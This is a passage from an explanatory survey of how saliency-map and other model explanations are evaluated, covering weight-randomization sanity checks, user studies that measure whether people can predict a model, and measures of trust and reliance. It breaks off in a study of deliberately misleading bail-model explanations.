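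These arguments explain high similarity partway through a cascade, but they explain less about full randomization, which also destroys the learned lower layers. In the 2018 experiments, Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same on fully randomized networks, including the network for bone X-rays. The Inception networks in those experiments have no skip connections of this kind.

### Do failing methods find the pixels that matter?

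Binder and colleagues also compared the weight test with an occlusion test, which changes the image instead of the model. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each map, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation ranks below those three on the weight test.

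*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) contains a similar comparison on VGG16. One measure records how often a map's highest-scoring pixel lies on the labeled object. Another adds up the drop in the class score as the researchers replace the top 20% of pixels, step by step, with the image's average color.

| Map | Top pixel on the object | Fall in class score |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.883 | 2.302 |
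| Integrated Gradients | 0.797 | 1.851 |
| Random scores | 0.458 | 1.585 |
| SplitLRP | 0.871 | 1.473 |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.827 | 1.245 |

Guided Backpropagation beats Integrated Gradients again, but the researchers had used separate images to pick its best layer and did not tune Integrated Gradients in this way. In the lower rows, random scores did better than SplitLRP and Grad-CAM++, even though those methods find the object far more often, which is a reason for caution about this kind of test. Scattered gray pixels may disturb the network more than a solid gray patch does. If so, the measure favors speckled maps for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces unnatural images and that the result depends on how the researcher alters them.

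The two tests may also disagree because blurring the object usually lowers an accurate classifier's confidence, so a map that simply outlines the object can do well on the occlusion test without containing much information about the weights. The occlusion results show that Guided Backpropagation often marks regions that matter to a working model. But an engineer looking for a fault needs to know whether the map would look different if the model were broken, which occlusion tests on a working model can't show.

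### Noise gets the best score

Maps can also pass the weight test for bad reasons. Binder and colleagues show this for SSIM. For a patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fractions stable. The first fraction is never more than 1 in absolute value, because $2|\mu_A\mu_B|$ is never more than $\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2$. If the covariance is not negative, the second fraction is smallest when the covariance is zero, which is what two patches of unrelated noise have on average. The similarity is then at most

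$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

For scores between 0 and 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009. If both variances are 0.05, the bound is $0.0009 / 0.1009$, or about 0.009. A faithful method's maps might keep a correlation of 0.5 because the lower layers of the model survived. The covariance is then 0.025, and with equal means the similarity is $0.0509 / 0.1009$, or about 0.50, so by this measure the faithful method looks far worse than a random-number generator.

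Changing the measure does not solve the problem. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for Spearman's rank correlation, whose minimum is zero if negative values are excluded, and for the mean squared difference between maps scaled to the same average squared score. This difference is 2 for unrelated maps with means of zero, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in the paper's experiments. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, which may explain some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights.

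Running the method twice on the trained model would reveal whether it was just generating random numbers, because the two maps would then differ even though the weights had not changed. This check would not reveal a noisy gradient, which is the same every time for the same image and weights. The researcher has to change the image slightly to detect that kind of noise.

### A modification that makes methods pass

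Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, showed that a small change can make a failing method pass. They noticed that gradient-times-input maps for a handwritten 3 show the 3 clearly whichever class they explain, which means much of the map has little to do with the chosen class. To fix this, they compute a map for every class and keep a pixel's positive score only if it is higher than that pixel's scores for all other classes, and a negative score only if it is lower. They set every other pixel to zero.

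With random weights, each of the $k$ classes is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, and equally likely to have the lowest. About $2/k$ of the pixels therefore stay in the map (Gupta and Arora count only the highest scores and give $1/k$). With ImageNet's 1,000 classes that is 0.2% of the pixels, so the map is almost blank. In a trained network, the predicted class's score is often two to four times the other class scores, which helps keep more pixels in the map.

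When Gupta and Arora randomized only the last layer of VGG-19, the modified maps went almost blank, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after they had randomized several blocks. The competition also removed much of the bird from LRP maps on VGG-16. In the label-randomization test, it removed the outline of a 3 that was still visible with gradient times input.

A blank map is a useful warning, and this method's maps visibly depend on the weights. But the competition would blank the map for random weights even if the pixels that survive in a trained network did not explain its decision. For trained networks, Gupta and Arora offer a theoretical argument with simulations and their own judgment that the maps look about as good as before. They suggest looking for subtler checks that damage the network less.

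### Two revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their first version, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), reduces noise in the maps before comparing them. It makes many slightly noisy copies of each image, generates a map for each copy, and averages the maps for the trained and randomized models separately before comparing the two averages. The results changed little beyond 50 copies. Hedström and colleagues also randomized from the bottom layer up, so that the learned lower layers could not keep passing on their features.

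The averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad, and barely affected Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP. This supports the claim that noise had made the gradient methods look better than they were. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The averaging also takes a lot of computation, and it may remove noise that users would see in the real maps.

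The second version, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes after full randomization:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the trained model's map, $\hat{e}$ is the random model's map, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels whose scores fall into the $i$-th of $B$ ranges. The complexity $\xi$ is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread evenly. For example, if 90% of the pixels in the trained model's map fall into one range and 10% into another, its complexity is 0.325. If the scores in the random model's map are spread evenly over four ranges, its complexity is 1.386, a rise of 326%. Hedström and colleagues expect a large rise from a faithful method because a random model's predictions are less certain, so its explanations should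 carry less information.

They applied this version to ten methods on four combinations of model and dataset. No method was consistently best, and the rankings were very different from those of the original test. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Random scores, included as a control, did worse than under the original test, as they should, but Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP still ranked below them in some settings.

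The formula also has a weakness, because its result doesn't depend on where the scores are. If randomization moved every bright pixel from a tumor to the background without changing the brightness values, the complexity would stay the same and the method would score zero. A method that always returned the original image would also score zero.

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by giving each one a reliability score between 0 and 1. A reliable test gives stable results under small disturbances to the image or model and different results under severe ones. Across 16 combinations of model, dataset and group of explanation methods, one of the revised versions always scored highest, but often by less than the variation between repeated runs. The best score was 0.740, and the original test scored between 0.523 and 0.691. The revisions help somewhat, but none of the three tests is reliable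 enough to be the only basis for choosing an explanation method.

### The same method on images and text

A method that fails on images may pass on text. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested Integrated Gradients with and without its final multiplication by the input's difference from the baseline. On an Inception image classifier, the maps made with the multiplication kept the structure of the photograph as the researchers randomized more layers. The maps made without it looked random from the third randomization step on, and their SSIM was about half that of the maps made with it.

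Kokhlikyan and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether sentences from movie reviews were positive or negative. After they randomized the model's weights, the median cosine similarity between the new and original explanations was close to zero for both versions. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and they summed the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel in the sum, and the list has no visible structure like the outline of a bird in an image.

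The rank correlations varied widely around their medians, more than they did for images. A sentence has few words to rank, so chance can produce a high or low correlation. Sign flips could also bring the median close to zero even if the same words stayed important, so the comparison would be stronger if it also used absolute scores. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users compare explanations with and without multiplying by the input, to see how much of the pattern comes from the input.

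### Ruling methods out and ranking them

None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld say so explicitly, and Binder and colleagues agree that changing the weights should change the model's predictions and therefore the explanation. They object to using similarity scores to rank methods that have passed the test. A lower score may mean the method is more sensitive to the weights, or only that its maps are noisier. Binder and colleagues would use the test only to decide whether randomizing the weights affects the explanation.

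Papers from 2026 mostly use the test as one check among several. *GeoXplain* reports a cascade on Aurora, a weather model, in which the maps grew less similar to the originals as more of the network was randomized. They collapsed completely only when the randomization reached the layers that first process the input, which fits the argument about surviving lower layers. Two methods did well when Angelakis altered the image, but he treats those results with caution because the methods' maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of almost 1.

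*Playing the Network Backward* reports rank correlation and HOG similarity but leaves out SSIM because of objections by Binder and colleagues. This answers only part of the criticism, since Binder and colleagues' result about noise also applies to rank correlation. The paper also sets the similarity to zero when a map is constant. LIME correctly produced such maps for a fully randomized ResNet-50, because the network's output no longer responded to the image segments that LIME hides.

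A pass-or-fail test still needs a threshold. Hedström and colleagues count any change as a pass, and by that standard every method they tested passes, including Guided Backpropagation. This standard excludes little except methods like edge detection, which never use the model. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person could tell the maps apart, and by that standard Guided Backpropagation fails on ordinary photographs. The threshold should depend on who or what will use the map, because a program that monitors a model could use differences too small for a doctor to see.

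Lucatelli and colleagues use a statistical test for part of this decision. They compare the correlations for each forecast in pairs, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to check whether the differences between their comparisons are larger than chance would produce. When they display a random model's map next to the trained model's, they choose the random seed whose map is most similar, so readers see the hardest case. A significant difference shows that training affected the explanation, but the difference may be too small for a forecaster to notice.

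## Testing whether explanations help people predict a model

Simulatability studies directly test whether people know what a model will do, usually through forward simulation, in which people predict the model's outputs, including its mistakes. A person who can tell a trained model's map from a random model's map may still be unable to make these predictions.

### Running the study

The researcher first states what participants should be able to do by the end of the study, such as predict whether a classifier will label a new photograph "husky" or "wolf". *ConSim* (2025) divides the study into three phases. Participants read a description of the task, then study examples of inputs with the model's outputs and sometimes explanations, and finally predict the outputs for different inputs. Their score is the share of predictions they get right.

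People can score well on a prediction test without understanding the model. For example, they can remember the answers if the test repeats inputs from the training phase, so the test needs new inputs.

The test should also leave out the explanations, because they can give the answer away. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine a map that only encodes the classifier's output. Participants who saw it during the test would predict perfectly without knowing how the classifier works.

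This effect can be large. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict the outputs of models that classify rows of data with five features each. One group never saw explanations. Another trained with colored bars that showed how strongly each feature counted for or against a label, and took the test both with and without the bars.

| Dataset | Bars visible at test | Bars hidden at test | Never saw explanations |
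|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover Type | 94.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Adult Income | 85.8% | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| Wine Quality | 83.8% | 66.7% | 61.3% |

With the bars in view, participants could add them up to get the label. On the forest data, this produced an apparent gain of almost 37 points, which disappeared when the bars were hidden. Gains of 11 and 5 points remained on the other two datasets. Rawshan and colleagues describe these gains as significant in general, but the tests in their appendix don't support this for the colored bars on any dataset. The only significant gain with explanations hidden came from a simpler display without signs, on the wine data.

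When the explanations are hidden, the test measures what people have learned and can apply to a new case. But a doctor who will always have the map on screen may care more about whether it helps while she is looking at it.

People can also score well by using prior knowledge. Suppose a classifier identifies the animal in an image and is right 90% of the time. Someone who recognizes the animals can predict 90% of its outputs by naming the animal, without learning anything about the classifier. If the test images are chosen so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, the same strategy scores 50%. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs within each class, so that always giving the same answer would also score 50%. But participants then see far more mistakes than the model normally makes, so they might predict it better or worse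 in ordinary use than they did in the test.

People also learn from examples alone. In one of Colin and colleagues' tasks, participants without explanations improved from 55.7% to 66.2% between the first test and the second. Without this comparison group, researchers would credit that improvement to the explanations.

People who are given explanations have more to look at, and may pay closer attention for that reason. Colin and colleagues therefore gave another group maps that contain no information about the classifier. A program made these maps without using the classifier, by marking the parts of a picture likely to catch the eye. If they raise accuracy as much as real explanations do, the gain can't be due to information about the model.

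Finally, each participant should be in only one group. Someone who takes the test without explanations and then again with them may improve through practice. Colin and colleagues criticize Hase and Bansal for testing people in that order. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) still uses this two-phase design, with explanations a language model writes about its own outputs. Separate groups avoid the practice effect but require more participants, because differences in ability between people no longer cancel out.

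### Five methods on text and tables

Hase and Bansal wanted to isolate the effect of explanations, which they thought no earlier study had done. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, and 39 tests with 2,166 responses remained after exclusions. The participants predicted the outputs of either a model that classified sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, or one that used census data to estimate whether a person earned more than $50,000.

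Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed the most important features and their weights. Anchor gave a rule under which the output would almost always stay the same. The Prototype method showed a similar known case, and the Decision Boundary method showed a series of edits that would change the output. The Composite method combined all four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its true label and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They did this once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original output. The altered version had a 50% chance of getting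 the same output as the original.

Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output 62.7% of the time on text and 70.7% on tabular data. The table shows the change in percentage points after explanations, with 95% confidence intervals, for both tests combined. It also shows participants' average rating, from 1 to 7, of whether the explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did."

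| Method | Text: change | Text: rating | Tabular: change | Tabular: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 4.78 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 3.86 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 4.45 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 3.85 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | 4.61 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 4.47 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME on tabular data had a clear effect. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test instead, the Prototype method raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test but lowered it by 2.6 points in the forward test. They suggest that Prototype explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input.

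Even these two positive results are uncertain. Each grouping contains ten comparisons, so a standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The p-values were 0.014 for LIME and 0.032 for the Prototype method.

Participants' ratings poorly predicted how much the explanations helped them. On tabular data, they gave the Composite method the second-highest rating, although it improved their predictions by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal also compared ratings with accuracy on individual answers in the counterfactual test. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 points, and the range for tabular data was similar. A modest relationship is still possible, but a researcher would have learned little from the ratings alone about whether the explanations helped.

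Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned because they could not look back at the examples during the forward test. Later studies changed this part of the design.

### Predicting the model and changing its answer

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people much more access to the model. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People classify only about 60% of the reviews correctly, while the classifiers reach almost 90%, so participants had little prior knowledge they could rely on.

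For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's output. They then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its answer, without changing the experience the review described. During training, highlights showed which words mattered to the classifier, and the output, confidence and highlights changed as participants typed. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so participants had less to remember. Over 30 reviews, a participant saw the classifier's response to about 225 different texts.

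The explanations still did not help people predict the outputs. One classifier was a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, a kind of model many researchers consider easy to understand. Participants who saw the actual weights correctly predicted its output 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those without explanations. For a classifier based on BERT, the figures were 56.4% with LIME, 56.6% with Integrated Gradients and 57.1% without explanations.

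These percentages combine all the guesses from training and testing, including those participants made before seeing many explanations, so they could hide some improvement toward the end. But accuracy was so close to chance that most participants can't have learned to predict either classifier well.

When editing reviews, participants who could see the linear model's weights reversed its answer on 36.7% of the training reviews, compared with 8.2% for the group without explanations. After the weights were hidden, the rates were 16.0% and 15.0%. At test, the group trained with weights lowered the model's confidence by about 3 points more than the other group. The paper describes this difference as significant at the 5% level, but the confidence interval in its table, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

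For BERT, neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients improved editing at test, but explanations from a linear model did. Arora and colleagues trained the linear model to imitate BERT, highlighted words according to its weights, and listed the 20 words most strongly associated with each class. At test, without the list or the highlights, participants who had seen these explanations lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points and reversed its answer on 31.6% of the reviews, compared with 9.2 points and 12.4% for the group without explanations.

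The same participants correctly predicted BERT's output only 55.7% of the time, slightly less often than the group without explanations. Arora and colleagues note that people may learn some of the words that influence a model without learning how all the words in a review combine. Remembering one such word can be enough to edit a review in a way that lowers the classifier's confidence, but predicting its output requires weighing every word. The editing task showed that these participants had learned something the prediction task missed, but on its own it would have exaggerated how much they learned.

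### Six attribution methods in three scenarios

Colin and colleagues ran the largest of the early studies on images. They recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed the results of the 723 who passed screening. Participants had to complete a practice session and a quiz about the instructions. In each test, they also had to correctly answer a trap question about an image whose answer was still on the screen.

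Everyone who passed had worked in one of three scenarios.

- *Husky or wolf.* The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Explanations should reveal this bias.
- *Two families of leaves.* Laypeople can't easily tell the leaves apart. Explanations should reveal the features the classifier had found, such as veins or leaf edges.
- *Kit fox or red fox.* A standard ImageNet classifier often confused these animals. Explanations should show why it made mistakes.

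In the husky and fox scenarios, the classifier was wrong on half of the images shown. In each scenario, Colin and colleagues compared groups given explanations from six attribution methods, a group given no explanations, and a control group given maps that ignored the classifier. Each group had about 30 people, who studied five images and predicted the classifier's output for seven new ones, then repeated this twice with new images. During each test, they could look back at the five images they had just studied.

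The Utility score compares people trained with explanations to people trained without them. After $K$ training images, it is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without explanations}}$$

With Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, people were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three tests. The group without explanations scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The average of the three ratios is

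$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{77.6}{55.7} + \frac{85.7}{66.2} + \frac{84.1}{62.9}\right) = \frac{1.393 + 1.295 + 1.337}{3} = 1.34$$

Colin and colleagues define the overall score as the area under the curve of these ratios, which gives nearly the same result. A score of 1.34 means Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about a third, or 21 percentage points on average.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
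| Control map, ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The asterisks mark groups that did significantly better than the group without explanations. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the class score changes.

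SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant benefit in two scenarios, so Colin and colleagues call it the most useful overall. But the best method depended on the task. Grad-CAM's coarse maps worked well for a classifier that relied on a large area of background. The plain gradient barely helped people predict the husky and wolf classifier, but it was among the best methods for the leaf classifier, which relied on fine details. Colin and colleagues suggest that each method suits features of a certain size, which would explain why the plain gradient helped more with leaves.

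The control maps show that the gains in the husky and leaf scenarios did not come merely from seeing an extra picture. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, since the control group did slightly better on leaves than the group without explanations, and Colin and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups in any scenario.

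### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues used a deletion test, similar to Binder and colleagues' occlusion test, to check whether the maps were less faithful there, but the faithfulness scores did not explain the failure. In the scenarios where maps did help, some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were the least useful. Two other faithfulness measures predicted usefulness no better.

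Colin and colleagues find this alarming, because researchers develop new methods to score well on such measures. They suggest that focusing on faithfulness may even make explanations less useful, but six methods per scenario are too few to establish that. Such tests can also rank random scores above a real explanation method, as happened on VGG16. The results are a good reason not to use a deletion score in place of a study with people, but they don't show that people learn as much from an unfaithful map as from a faithful one.

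Colin and colleagues also tested whether the maps failed because they were too complicated to read, estimating each map's complexity from its compressed file size. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but complexity did not explain the failure on foxes either.

### Where the model looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues favor the explanation that attribution maps show where the important pixels are but not what the classifier responds to in them. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their size, shape or color. This matters more when the two animals being classified have similar-looking ears than when a map highlights snow, because a viewer can immediately see how snow differs from grass.

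To test this idea, Colin and colleagues cut out the most highlighted patches for each class and used a program that estimates how similar two patches look to a person. For huskies and wolves, the similarity scores ranged from 0.241 for Grad-CAM to 0.309 for gradient times input. Methods with lower scores were more useful, in almost perfect order. For the foxes, every method scored at least 0.378. They suggest that maps, however faithful, may stop helping above a certain level of similarity.

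Their results for leaves contradict a simple similarity threshold. Integrated Gradients significantly improved people's predictions on the leaves, even though its similarity score of 0.411 was higher than on the foxes. Unlike the other scenarios, Colin and colleagues chose the pair of foxes because the classifier confused them so often, and its mistakes may not have followed any rule simple enough to learn from 15 images.

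If the missing "what" is the problem, explanations that use visual concepts, such as pointed ears, should do better. *CRAFT* (2022) presents one such method and evaluates it with the same Utility score. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared CRAFT with an older concept method, ACE, and with their own method, also called VisionLogic, which looks for image regions that switch off an internal feature of the model when blurred. They followed Colin and colleagues' procedure, with 465 participants after screening. The leaf images were no longer available, so they used images of otters and beavers instead.

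| Map | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

The VisionLogic group did significantly better than every other group on huskies and wolves. On otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report significant gains only over the ACE and CRAFT groups, and the VisionLogic group had just 18 people. None of the explanations helped with the foxes, which matches the earlier result and, according to Geng and colleagues, CRAFT's own evaluation.

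The new fox result is hard to interpret, though. People without explanations already predicted the classifier 84% to 89% of the time, compared with about 60% in the earlier study of the same two animals. The images must have been much easier, perhaps because participants could do well by recognizing the fox. On otters and beavers, the group without explanations scored between 84.4% and 92.2%, so perfect predictions would have given a Utility score of only 1.13, close to VisionLogic's 1.10. A Utility score therefore means little without the underlying accuracy figures, and scores from studies with different baselines are not comparable.

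The display also makes this a weak test of the "what" hypothesis. Geng and colleagues presented all three concept methods as boxes on the images to keep the comparison fair. A box around an ear shows where to look, much as a heat map does, and participants had to work out the concept themselves.

### Interpreting a gain or a null result

People can predict a model's answers correctly while being wrong about what determines them. Suppose a map leads someone to conclude that the classifier answers "wolf" for bright pictures, when it actually responds to snow. Her predictions will be right as long as the snowy pictures are the bright ones. They would fail only on unusual images, such as snow at night. Hiding explanations during the test stops people from reading the answer from them, but it doesn't prevent this mistake.

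Rawshan and colleagues found several such strategies when they asked 20 students to think aloud. Some students recalled an earlier case with similar values and gave the same answer. Others used only a few features, and some looked for patterns in the importance scores without considering the features' values. These strategies can work without resembling the model's computation, so a high test score shows only that people can predict the model's outputs on inputs like those in the test.

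The results of a user study hold only for the people and task tested. Colin and colleagues' participants were online workers who spent a few minutes choosing between two classes, while an engineer may work with the same model for months. Replacing participants with a language model makes studies cheaper but does not solve this problem, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models used this way can make predictions without using the explanations. Predicting a model accurately is also different from trusting it, so trust has to be measured separately.

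A study may find no improvement even if the explanation method is useful. The display may be hard to use. On the forest data, people who could see signed bars during the test scored 94.7%, while those who saw the same kind of scores without the signs scored 61.7%. The training may be too short or rely too much on memory, as some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported. The study may also have too few participants to detect a real benefit. For all five methods on text, Hase and Bansal's confidence intervals include gains of more than 10 percentage points, so their null results don't rule out that some of these explanations help considerably.

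## Measuring trust and reliance

A doctor who can predict a classifier's outputs still has to decide in each case whether to act on them. Researchers who study that decision measure how satisfied she is with the explanation, how much she says she trusts the model, and how much she relies on its outputs. They sometimes treat one measure as a substitute for another, but the three can differ. She may like the explanation of a model she distrusts, or follow such a model because she has no time to check it.

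### Rating scales

Researchers usually measure satisfaction and stated trust with questionnaires. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues define satisfaction as feeling that one understands the system and being content with the explanation. The simplest way to measure trust is to have people rate a single statement. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a seven-point scale.

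Kares and colleagues object that one question reveals little about an attitude with several sides. Longer questionnaires have problems too. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that total scores on a trust questionnaire rose with every format of explanation tested. The subscales that rose included familiarity with such systems and the general propensity to trust them. Explaining one program seems unlikely to make someone trust machines more in general, so part of the increase may reflect practice or goodwill.

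### Following right outputs and wrong ones

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI systems. Eight of the experiments measured the agreement fraction, which is how often people's decisions match the model's output. Eight measured the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer after seeing the output. Neither measure depends on whether the model was right. To measure overreliance (accepting wrong outputs) and underreliance (rejecting right ones), researchers have to score decisions on right and wrong outputs separately.

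Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of cases, and people follow a share $r$ of its right outputs and a share $w$ of its wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output gives the right decision, and people's accuracy is

$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

The difference $r - w$ measures how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones. In this invented example, the model is right on 80 of 100 cases.

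| Group | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Overall agreement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70% | 62% |
| Explanation A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80% | 68% |
| Explanation B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80% | 84% |

Explanation A makes people follow the model more, and they would probably also report more trust in it. But they are no better at spotting its mistakes, since $r - w$ is still zero. Their accuracy rises by six points only because the model is usually right, and would not rise at all with a model that is right half the time. Explanation B produces the same overall agreement, so a researcher who measured only agreement could not tell it from A. But with B, $r - w$ is 50 points, and people make better decisions than the model would alone.

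Estimating $w$ requires enough wrong outputs. A model that is right 95% of the time makes about one mistake in 20 cases, which is too few to assess a participant. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, each participant therefore saw eight problems, four of which the AI system had answered wrongly.

Agreement is also a weak measure because people may have reached the same answer without the model. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore answered first, then saw the model's output and could revise. This allows two more precise measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's wrong first answers that she corrects after seeing the right answer from the model. Relative self-reliance is the share of her right first answers that she keeps after seeing a wrong answer from the model. If she corrects 12 of 20 wrong answers and keeps 5 of 10 right ones,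 her scores are 0.6 and 0.5. An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive will raise the first score and lower the second. Neither score includes cases where the person and the model start with the same mistake, so they can't show whether an explanation makes her more certain of it.

For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

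Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's estimate, and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who values an apartment at \$800,000, sees the model's estimate of \$1.2 million, and settles on \$1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The real price determines whether that is too much or too little reliance.

### Placebo explanations

In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library's copy machine to let her go first. When she had only a few pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed if she said she had to make copies, which is not a real reason.

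In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with software. They asked 30 people with IT backgrounds, in three groups of ten, to use a meal-planning app on behalf of their mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm. The third saw "real" explanations, which mentioned calorie needs and the system's certainty.

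| Number of people who | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups are small, and Eiband and colleagues report only descriptive results. The placebo also had some content, because one of its texts included a promise that the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have believed the promise. Since there was no right choice of lunch, their choice doesn't show whether they relied on the app too much.

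Still, the app was a mock-up with no working algorithm. Even the "real" explanations described calculations that the app never made, yet all ten people who read them said they trusted the algorithm. An explanation can therefore raise trust without depending on any model. The same could happen with a heat map that does not depend on a classifier's learned weights, so a gain in trust is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

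Placebo explanations don't always raise trust. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which they raised trust when people thought the explanation came from a human, but not when they thought it came from a machine. The paper also describes a chess experiment in which learners scored higher on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebos. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared faithful explanations with random ones and found that neither raised self-reported trust. But when the classifier was 76% accurate, the way people changed their own labels after seeing its predictions showed the most trust with faithful explanations and the most mistrust with random ones.

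People sometimes notice a bad explanation, but they may do so because it looks odd rather than because it is unfaithful. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of its real accuracy.

### A misleading explanation that matches the outputs

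Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built explanations to win unjustified trust. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and missed court dates, and most wanted it to ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite and generated three explanations of it as if-then rules.

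In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Match with the model's outputs | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
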